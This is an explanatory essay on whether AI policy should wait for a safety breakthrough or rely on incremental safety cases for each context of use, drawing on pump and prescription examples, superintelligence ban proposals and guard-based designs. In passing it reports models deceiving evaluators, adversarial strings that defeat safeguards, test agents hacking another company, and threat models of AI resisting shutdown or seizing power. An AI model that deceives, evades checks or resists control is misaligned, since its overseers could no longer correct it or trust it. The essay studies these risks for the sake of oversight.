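# Should AI policy demand a safety breakthrough or incremental assurance?

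## What assurance is and why AI strains it

Governments that want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe can demand a breakthrough, meaning a new method or theory that would establish the safety of a whole class of AI systems. Or they can demand incremental assurance, in which developers build confidence in the safety of one system in one context at a time and revise that confidence as evidence comes in. People who study AI risk disagree about which of these governments should demand, and for which systems.

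Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from safety engineering, which tries to keep systems such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices from doing harm. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm. They estimate the risk from each hazard by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and then try to reduce that risk. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong.

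Engineers often set out their reasoning in a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, carmakers, nuclear operators and armed forces now use safety cases.

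### A worked example: the infusion pump

*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) presents part of a safety case for an imaginary infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a programmed rate. Weinstock and Goodenough compare making a safety case to arguing before a jury, which would have good reason to doubt an argument without evidence and could not tell what the evidence proved without an argument. So a safety case needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that joins them.

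The top claim is that the pump is safe for use on patients. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers break it down by hazard. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, names four broad hazards in its 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*: errors in delivery, the wrong therapy, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or an air bubble in a blood vessel. The guidance then lists dozens of narrower hazards and their possible causes, from kinked tubes to pets that tamper with the pump. The maker has to match every hazardous situation to at least one control and show that the control works in the finished device. Three such chains of hazard, control and evidence might run as follows.

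| Hazard | One possible cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient receives too little of the drug | Battery runs out | Alarm before the battery dies | Timed tests; analysis of the algorithm that estimates remaining charge |
| Patient receives the wrong dose | One press of a key registers twice | Keypad design that filters out the second signal | Keypad tests; error logs from pumps in use |
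| Air enters the patient's bloodstream | Caregiver does not fully fill the tube with fluid beforehand | Air sensor and alarm | Tests of the sensor in the final design |

A single row can take a lot of work, as the battery example shows. Patients walk to the bathroom with the pump on battery power, and if the battery dies, the drug stops. Weinstock and Goodenough's sample requirement is that the alarm must start between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and the electrical load also changes how long they last. The maker therefore has to test both new and well-used batteries under different loads, or the results will be misleading.

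A pump could pass all of those tests and still harm someone. Ten minutes may be too short for a nurse to drop another task and plug the pump in, other machines in the room may drown out the alarm, or staff may learn to ignore it if it sounds too early. Whether these problems arise depends on the context of use, which is the task, users, surroundings and limits within which the makers intend a system to operate. Some dangers lie outside the case. For example, the pump cannot detect that a doctor prescribed amoxicillin but meant acenocoumarol.

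Even for a device this simple, a safety case is not a proof. Hawkins works through a similar case for an insulin pump, with the claim that it is "adequately safe for routine use", and specifies which pump, what level of risk, and which uses count as routine. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins then challenges the claim. Hospital staff might use the pump in ways the guide does not cover, or the log might be missing a hazard. In the example, it omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which earlier pumps had caused. The engineers add this hazard, defend how they compiled the log, and set up a way for users to report unforeseen hazards.

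A careless safety case can leave serious dangers unnoticed. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise.

Pump engineers do have a design they can go back and check. Manufacturers told the FDA that the causes of some pump problems were "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these problems to design faults the manufacturers could have corrected.

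### Where a learned system breaks the method

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumptions behind a classical safety case. The assumptions are that engineers build to a precise specification, analysts can list the hazards systematically, the parts behave in ways engineers understand, the same input gives the same output, and the design stays fixed between certifications. Modern AI undermines nearly all of these assumptions because it learns. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples.

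**There is no full specification.** Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text, and they find out afterwards what it can do. A good answer to a medical question has no specification like "between 10 and 15 minutes". *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) points out that fairness, too, lacks a common mathematical definition that testers could use. Testers often ask instead whether the AI does worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified either.

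Specifications caused problems long before AI. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an old example of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave "all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that let in more catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Engineers still have to piece requirements together from regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The reactor's engineers could at least find and rewrite the misleading sentence, whereas a language model's behaviour does not follow from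 any sentence in a specification.

**Behaviour comes from training, not design.** Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) observe in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that traditional safety assessment works from design documents or code, so it suits parts that learn from data poorly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because of faults in its design that only a design change can remove. Some AI researchers have borrowed methods built for random hardware failures, and Khlaaf argues that these will not uncover the faults that matter. In a learned system, nobody wrote the faulty part either, so developers have to retrain the network or add safeguards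 around it, and then test again.

Shaw goes further and argues that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. That seems a little too strong, since safety engineers routinely accept probabilities for hardware. The difficulty is knowing when a probability still applies. A failure rate measured on one set of inputs may be a poor guide to the rate on another, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues note that learned components often fail when the data they meet in operation drift from their training data.

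An engineer can find the rule that estimates battery life in the pump's code, but the numbers in a neural network aren't labelled with what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out, but Lee and colleagues hold that engineers cannot yet trace a large network's behaviour to causes inside it. A safety case that examines a system part by part therefore cannot continue inside the network, and has to rely on how the network behaves from the outside.

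**The inputs are open-ended.** A language model accepts any text, whereas a pump accepts a few numbers and can check them against a library of permitted doses. Wallin and Reddie give the example of strings that look like gibberish but get the model past its safeguards when a user adds them to a request.

Machine learning is only part of the difficulty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, attributes much of it to the open road, where no one can list in advance everything a car will meet. A hand-coded driving system would face the same problem. This argument looks sound for cars. If it is right, a regulator can remove part of the difficulty by restricting where a system may operate, without any advance in the science of neural networks.

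**Behaviour changes with updates and with the software around the model.** The FDA expects a separate safety case for every newly developed pump and expects most modifications to need a new submission. Many companies that build products on a language model do not control the model. Its developer may update it without notice, and the evidence they gathered on the old version may no longer hold. Changing the model's instructions, the documents it can search or the tools it can use can also alter its behaviour, even if the model itself stays the same.

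Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a flawed configuration file. Shaw recounts that the company had validated its code months earlier and regarded the new file as only data. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that surprising behaviour is not new in complex systems, and that checking each component against its specification has never shown how the components would interact.

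On several counts, AI differs from older technology only in degree, as Lee and colleagues concede. They argue that older technology is uncertain too, but that with AI the uncertainty lies in different places and appears at different times. Pump engineers settle most questions at the design stage, whereas AI developers discover much of what they need to know in testing and after release, and never reach a point where they have learned all of it.

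### What it means for failure modes to be poorly characterised

Engineers and officials often say that the failure modes of AI are "not well characterised". The phrase can mean three things, which need different remedies.

A system may fail in a way that nobody yet knows about. The allergic reactions in Hawkins's example were unknown until someone reported them. Attacks in which a user persuades a model to play a character who ignores the rules were also unknown until people tried models under realistic conditions. Repeating an existing test will not reveal a failure that the test was not designed to detect. Finding new kinds of failure takes people who search for them and reports from actual use.

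The frequency of a failure may be unknown even when the kind of failure is familiar. In an illustrative risk entry for a language model that produces biased text, Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. That hundredfold range reflects real uncertainty, but a regulator cannot tell from it whether a hospital should expect one bad output a month or several a day.

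The trigger may instead be unknown. Developers know that some strings of gibberish will defeat a model's safeguards, and they may know how often a given attack succeeds, but they cannot say in advance which strings will work. An average failure rate therefore offers limited reassurance, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

### The model, the system and the use

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus everything around it, including instructions, filters, tools, a screen, the staff who act on its output, and any monitoring by the operator. The FDA defines an "infusion pump system" just as broadly, to include the tubing, the network connection, the room, the user and the patient. It also warns that some hazards arise even when the pump works as specified, because a person misreads a display or silences an alarm.

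Whether a model causes harm usually depends on the system it is used in. A model that sometimes invents a reference might be tolerable in a tool for a librarian, who will look the reference up, but it could be dangerous in a tool that advises on doses at night with no pharmacist on duty. A hospital therefore learns very little from a claim that the model is "safe" unless the claim names the use.

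Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. This is a description of the conditions under which a system should behave properly, and it gives analysts a boundary within which to look for hazards. A general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and was not built for any one of them, has no such boundary. Khlaaf argues that this makes its risks intractable to assess, because it has too many possible applications. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, similarly concludes that some assurance methods already work for narrow applications, while those for systems built on large language models "remain in their infancy". The two camps disagree, among other things, about whether every serious danger can be tied to a particular use.

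### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Khlaaf also objects that many AI researchers treat "safety" as much the same thing as alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. In engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, meaning a requirement about what the system should do, and a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still hurt people. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. On this view, even a complete solution to alignment would leave the safety work to be done. Alignment still matters, because a system with aims of its own might work around the controls that a safety case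 relies on.

Some writers go further and treat AI safety as part of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Engineering Conception and find it suggested in 2023 work by Weidinger and colleagues. They reject it because it excludes research that aims to reduce harm by other means, such as philosophical work on what goals an advanced AI might adopt, or proposals to license models according to the computing power used to build them. They are equally critical of reserving the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes from future systems. They would apply it to any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

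Their argument concerns the boundaries of a research field, and a regulator could accept it and still ask developers for hazard logs and safety cases. But the argument is relevant to who helps write the logs, because engineers can control only the hazards that somebody has thought of. One of the most debated hazards of advanced AI is that a system might gather resources and power because they would help with almost any goal. Philosophers raised this hazard before there was any accident to investigate.

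## The case for demanding a breakthrough first

If an advanced AI might gather power for itself, incremental assurance may come too late. People who hold this view want a safety breakthrough before anyone builds such a system, and they have proposed two policies. One would prohibit the most capable systems until scientists know how to make them safe. The other would have governments fund the search for that knowledge. A government could do both, but some of the best-known advocates of each policy reject the other.

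### Prohibition until safety is shown

The most prominent call for prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want it kept in place until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement's website has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the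 political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The signatories ask for a scientific consensus, which does not strictly require a proof. Even a complete solution to alignment would leave the prohibition in force if the public still objected.

In a US poll the institute also released, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people who did not choose the status quo may have wanted ordinary regulation or had no view.

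*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a starker version of the case. MIRI has spent two decades studying how to align superintelligent AI and now thinks the field is nowhere near an answer. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. They want nobody to build superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that humanity would survive it. As a first step they propose an "off switch", the means to carry out a shutdown. Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a halt. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who reject a full ban, because it would also help with smaller mishaps, such as AIs that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet.

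MIRI's condition is that people *can* build superintelligence safely, whereas the statement's signatories want agreement that people *will* do so safely. The difference matters if a careful developer finds a solution and a careless one ignores it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. On this view, a breakthrough would not remove the need for regulation.

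Miotti thinks that governments could verify a ban on superintelligence. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. But this may not last, because better algorithms and more efficient chips could make a superintelligence project small enough to hide. That is one reason to act soon. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September article for TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

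Miotti responds to doubts that rival powers would cooperate by pointing out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because several more governments have built nuclear weapons since then. Miotti says that just building superintelligence could be catastrophic, even if only one project succeeds.

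Advocates also disagree about where to begin. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the UK ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states. MIRI thinks that action by the US and a few allies would not be enough. Legislators have also taken up the idea of a ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports on bills in the UK and the US.

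A group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a milder proposal to slow development without making it wait for a particular discovery. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that delay gives society more time to solve the problems, and co-author Thomas Larsen suggests spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### A publicly funded search

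The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a crash programme. Samuel Hammond proposed a version for AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate on safety research and disclose their plans in confidence. It would also build data centres isolated from outside networks. Companies could do low-risk work freely, but they would have to accept safety tests and outside audits for models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, the most advanced model at the time. They could do the riskiest training only in government facilities.

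Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could afford, including some that it had reason to think dangerous, so that researchers could see the problems years before they appeared in commercial models. The plan was not meant to slow AI down. Outside scientists would get access to the inner workings of large models, which few of them could study. Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so several billion dollars would have put the government well ahead of companies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

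Governments have started much more modest programmes. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), published in July 2025, includes a heading on "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme, a place for these topics in the national research strategy, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

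That passage is a request for better science and doesn't require anyone to wait for it. The stated purpose of the "fundamental breakthroughs" is to let the US use AI more fully in national security, and elsewhere in the plan the White House tells federal agencies to give language models to every employee whose work could benefit. People who cite the passage as official support for a breakthrough-first policy are reading too much into it.

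The research programme now exists, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out its agenda. DARPA, the US defence research agency, drew up the agenda with two civilian bodies after a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. It promises "breakthroughs", but many of the problems it lists would be familiar to a safety engineer. It asks researchers to trace failures that emerge only after a long series of actions, to build sandboxes (sealed environments) that contain even an untrustworthy AI, and to design tests whose results predict behaviour in real use. DARPA wants those test results to serve as evidence in "a broader assurance case", alongside monitoring and containment. If the programme succeeds, it may mostly improve incremental assurance.

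The UK-led Alignment Project is closer to a search for new theory. Its organisers worry that methods that work on today's models may fail on future ones. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says the project has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. One goes to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in line. Physicists at Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get.

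If all the money went to these 60 projects, each would receive £450,000 on average. That is a normal size for an academic research grant, and the Manhattan Project cost several hundred times the total funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) argues that such research earns less than racing to build more capable systems, so governments have to spend far more on it.

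MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a real solution, because few people can tell one from a fatal mistake and many have strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The programme's leaders would have to be willing to reject every proposal at first, and MIRI thinks too few experts could do that. It expects the work to take much longer, possibly several generations of researchers.

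### The argument from an irreversible first failure

The main argument for settling safety in advance has four steps, and MIRI gives the fullest version of it.

1. A sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause irreversible harm, up to human extinction.
2. Methods that developers tuned on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.
3. So the first critical failure cannot serve as a lesson.
4. So developers must know that the system is safe beforehand.

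MIRI illustrates premise 1 with the chess program Stockfish, which takes an opponent's pieces because this helps it win. A far more capable system could likewise seize resources, or stop people from switching it off, without any malice. The premise requires only that such harm *could* happen, so someone who finds MIRI's 90% estimate absurd can still accept it. Hinton once suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments. Some critics who reject the premise regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the AI industry, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies may well benefit from such talk, but that has no bearing on whether the harm is possible.

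The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and this method stops working once people can no longer judge the answers. MIRI quotes OpenAI, which admitted in 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that "we need new scientific and technical breakthroughs."

MIRI also has a deeper reason, which is that no tester can safely recreate a genuine opportunity to seize control of the world. An AI with no chance of taking over may behave well because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly. Similarly, the way people play a board game reveals little about whether they would abuse real power, especially if they know that someone is watching. The makers of an infusion pump, by contrast, can recreate the conditions of use, for example by testing its alarm with worn-out batteries.

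A commenter on MIRI's post of *The Problem* on the web forum LessWrong objects that the argument depends on a very fast leap from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The commenter suggests that researchers might instead have something like three years to work with near-human systems. This would weaken premise 2 considerably, because each new system would differ less from the last and methods would be more likely to carry over. It would not remove the problem, since there would still be a first system that could succeed if it tried.

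Some of MIRI's own evidence suggests that researchers can learn from weak systems. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. The researchers could therefore study a form of deception in a system that posed little danger. MIRI draws a gloomier lesson, that clumsy early attempts at deception lead some observers to dismiss the threat.

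Hammond's plan effectively denies premise 3. If the first serious failure happens inside a sealed government facility, researchers can learn from it, and an AI caught misbehaving would give governments solid grounds for a shutdown. Hammond admits that such a project could jump straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but argues that if alignment is that hard, people may be doomed anyway. That reply assumes that a worldwide halt is impossible, which Miotti and MIRI dispute. It also assumes that the facility can contain the AI, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked another company, Hugging Face.

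Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the lead writer of the Action Plan, disputes premise 4. As the Marketing AI Institute reports, Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. A ban that could later be lifted would then need an official institution to build superintelligence, under the control of governments that already have armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin he preferred measures that would be worthwhile in many different futures, such as those that also make current products more reliable.

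There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4. If the first critical failure could be fatal, developers need very good grounds for confidence before they take the risk. A large body of ordinary evidence could supply those grounds without a breakthrough, unless we can learn almost nothing about stronger systems from weaker ones. So the case for a breakthrough requires a stronger version of premise 2, in which existing methods *will* fail or give no usable warning. MIRI believes this, but the commenter and Hammond do not, and their dispute is about a transition that nobody has yet observed.

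The argument also applies only to some systems. It gives no reason to withhold a drug pump or a library search tool until someone solves alignment, because failures in such systems are survivable and makers can learn from them. The Future of Life Institute accepts this and promotes "controllable AI tools" for medicine, energy and education.

### What would count as the breakthrough

Supporters describe what they are waiting for in quite different ways.

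| Who | What someone must show | Who has to be convinced |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Humanity can build superintelligence without destroying itself | Scientists, by consensus |
| Signatories of the Future of Life Institute statement | Development will be safe and controllable | Scientists, by broad consensus, and the public |
| Yoshua Bengio | The design makes systems fundamentally incapable of harming people | Not specified |
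| Jon Wolfsthal, a signatory and former White House official | The technology cannot escape human control | Developers and their funders |

Bengio's standard is by far the most demanding, because it covers deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. Hardly any useful technology would meet it if "incapable" has its normal meaning. MIRI's standard is much lower. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses in *AGI Ruin* that the difficulty is not in giving an AI perfect goals. A system could therefore meet MIRI's standard but not Bengio's.

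Some researchers hope to guarantee safety mathematically, an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Others think certainty is unattainable. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that only probabilistic solutions exist and that the bar "depends on how the technology develops". If he is right, someone has to decide what probability of disaster is low enough, and none of the standards in the table includes a number.

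The statement also gives no body the job of announcing that the condition has been met, though an existing UN-backed scientific panel on AI could report on whether a consensus had formed. MIRI's doubts about a crash programme apply here too. If few experts can recognise a real solution and many have reasons to exaggerate, a broad consensus might form around a wrong answer. MIRI adds that no theory of how a superintelligence will behave can get a real test until the superintelligence exists. The consensus would therefore have to rest mainly on theory, and scientists rarely agree about a theory before testing it under the conditions that matter.

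The signatories seem to disagree about whether this makes the prohibition permanent. Russell insists that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, holds that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. No research could ever satisfy the condition under that definition. MIRI's position is in between, since it thinks a safe design is possible in principle but does not expect one soon.

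Legislators would also have to define what they were prohibiting. The statement refers to AI that outperforms people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement lowers this to "most", which a system could reach much earlier. Miotti's definition includes the ability to overpower a country's security institutions, which officials could hardly confirm before it was too late. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the US senator's bill would ban. MIRI would answer that nobody can predict where the point of no return lies, so governments have to stop well short of it. This position is coherent, but it means prohibiting some systems that would have turned out to be harmless.

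### Who carries the burden of proof

Supporters answer most of these objections by arguing that the burden of proof belongs to developers. Russell points out that developers themselves give their technology a significant chance of causing human extinction, and asks whether adequate safety measures are too much to demand. If developers cannot say what evidence would show that their system is safe, supporters see that as a reason to refuse permission.

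In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, applies this principle by calling for licences that would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it. Companies that could not comply would lose access to the market, and executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm. Aguirre argues that governments already protect the public from every other industry in this way.

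The comparison with other industries supports part of this argument. The maker of an infusion pump has to show that it is safe, and the FDA does not have to prove it dangerous first. But the FDA also tells the maker which hazards to address and what sort of evidence to bring, and it does not ask for a guarantee. Putting the burden of proof on AI companies settles who has to persuade whom, and who loses out from delay while the question stays open, but a licensing office would still have to decide what evidence to accept.

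The strength of the case for demanding a breakthrough first depends on which systems the rule covers. If it covers only systems that could plausibly end human control, a government might reasonably refuse to approve any of them for years, since one wrong approval could be irreversible. Refusing to approve a general-purpose model that already helps doctors and programmers would be much harder to defend, because people would lose those benefits while they waited for a standard that nobody had written.

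## The case for incremental assurance in each context of use

Safety engineers already write separate standards of evidence for each kind of system, and some think governments should do the same for AI instead of waiting for a safety breakthrough. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, have developed this position in the most detail. They explain the method in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) and use it to advise governments in a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025).

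Like MIRI, Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody knows how to align an opaque neural network, and they call the problem "intractable". MIRI concludes that people should stop building more capable AI, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to stop relying on alignment and build safe systems around a network they do not trust.

### From AI that perceives to AI that does everything

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. At one end, "AI just does perception", as in a self-driving car that uses AI to recognise other road users and has plenty of conventional engineering around it. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, come next, and use AI that engineers have adapted to the job. Further along, a general language model does most of the work, and the rest of the system is little more than a wrapper. At the far end, "AI does everything", and a language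 model with some instructions and permission to press buttons takes on any task a person could do at a computer.

Assurance gets harder as systems become more general. When a system has one purpose, engineers can list the ways it might do harm and work out how dependable it has to be. For a general-purpose system, correct output is hard to specify, and harm may come from the system doing exactly what its user wants, such as finding weaknesses in someone else's software.

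As AI makes up more of a system, developers tend to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They stop asking whether the whole system is safe for its job and try to train the model itself to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong approach. A language model produces good and bad answers by the same process. Further training can suppress many of the bad ones but will miss some, because there are huge numbers of defects and each is rare.

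In the 2024 report they held that language models have no model of the world and that their output matches it only through chance and statistical association, though they allowed that implicit models might emerge in training. Their view is hard to reconcile with the work language models now do. But their argument from rare defects still holds, since a model could understand a great deal and yet fail in thousands of odd ways that nobody has found.

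### Checking the model from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby let a critical safety claim rest only on parts that engineers understand almost completely. This rules out the neural network, so they treat it as an untrusted black box and add a guard, a separate component that checks what the AI does during operation and steps in when a check fails. Engineers normally have to show that a system will behave properly in all circumstances, but a guard has an easier task because it only has to check the circumstances that arise.

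Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI at the boundary, so the safety argument doesn't rely on the AI.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must detect pedestrians, and conventional software cannot do this well enough. If the guard relies on the car's own AI to detect them, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose layered protection, in which a second AI system watches for danger and intervenes early and smoothly, and a simple emergency brake acts at the last moment. The safety argument depends on the brake. The second AI system is there to keep emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate.

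Sometimes it is easier to change the task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track does not need sophisticated AI to make sense of traffic.

Assurance therefore depends largely on whether people can check the output without using AI. They often can for plans, designs and computer code, but not for open-ended conversation. For example, if a trusted program confirms that no two trains need the same platform at once, it doesn't matter how an AI produced the timetable.

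### Prescription renewals

A clinic might use a language model to draft renewals of long-term prescriptions. When a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets, the model reads the request and the patient's record and fills in a form that specifies the patient, drug, strength, dose and quantity. A checker, which is rule-based software with no machine learning, then compares the form with the last prescription a doctor signed and with the clinic's records. Drafts that pass go to the pharmacy, and drafts that fail go to a pharmacist. The model cannot send anything directly to the pharmacy.

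The top claim of the safety case is that the system is safe enough to renew unchanged prescriptions for this clinic's adult patients. The clinic has to decide what "safe enough" means. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using human performance as a guide, though they warn that the public may forgive an AI less readily than a person. Suppose the clinic looks at its doctors' error rate and decides that at most one wrong renewal in 10,000 may get through.

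| Hazard | What the checker does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, strength or dose | Compares each entry with the last signed prescription | The doctor made a mistake in the original |
| Drug is no longer safe for the patient | Checks allergies, other medicines and recent test results | A nurse recorded a bad reaction only in a free-text note |
| Treatment should have ended | Checks the end date and the date of the last review | A doctor told the patient to stop but did not update the record |
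| Patient runs out of medicine | Raises an alarm if a rejected draft waits too long | No pharmacist is on duty |

A wrong renewal gets through only if the model makes an error and the checker misses it. If the model makes an error once in 200 drafts and the checker misses one error in 100, a wrong renewal gets through once in 20,000 drafts. At 500 renewals a day, the model alone would send out two or three wrong ones daily, but with the checker the clinic can expect one every 40 days.

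That multiplication is valid only if the model and the checker fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same records, so that the checker misses one in ten of the model's errors, the rate rises to one in 2,000 and the clinic misses its target.

The clinic also has to support several other claims:

- **The hazard list is complete enough.** Pharmacists help to write it, and engineers compare it with reports of past incidents.
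- **The model cannot bypass the checker.** Engineers inspect its permissions and try to break them.
- **The records are accurate.** Staff audit a sample against what patients and doctors report.
- **Rejected drafts get prompt attention.** The clinic measures how long they wait.

To measure the error rates, the clinic could run the model on past requests and have pharmacists mark the results. A run of 10,000 drafts would contain only about 50 errors, too few to measure the checker's miss rate if it is one in 100, so the engineers would also plant errors. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that evidence support "something useful" and not just "something measured". The clinic therefore has to argue from the tests that particular kinds of fault are absent, not just report that the checker passed a standard set.

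The assurance in this example doesn't require anyone to explain why the model makes mistakes. If the developer updates the model, the clinic has to measure the error rate again and see whether the checker can catch the new errors, but the evidence about permissions and waiting times still holds.

The example works because a renewal can be checked against a known answer. A new prescription has no such answer, so a checker would have to judge the diagnosis, which takes either AI or a doctor. Requiring a doctor to approve every draft may not add much protection. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, and a doctor who has just seen 199 good drafts may approve the 200th without reading it closely. The clinic could also have a second language model search the free-text notes for warnings. On Bloomfield and Rushby's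 approach, that would be a useful extra layer, but the safety case could not rely heavily on it.

### What Bloomfield and Rushby ask of governments

Their position paper ends with four messages to policymakers:

1. Regulate the deployed system and its context, not just the AI model, and encourage assurance cases for whole systems.
2. Prioritise tools and evidence that help the people responsible for a risk to understand it.
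3. Require or reward resilient designs, especially in high-risk uses, with external monitoring, diverse components, barriers between parts and fail-safe mechanisms.
4. Concentrate on present dangers from capable general-purpose AI, and stop giving disproportionate attention to "speculative, long-term existential risks".

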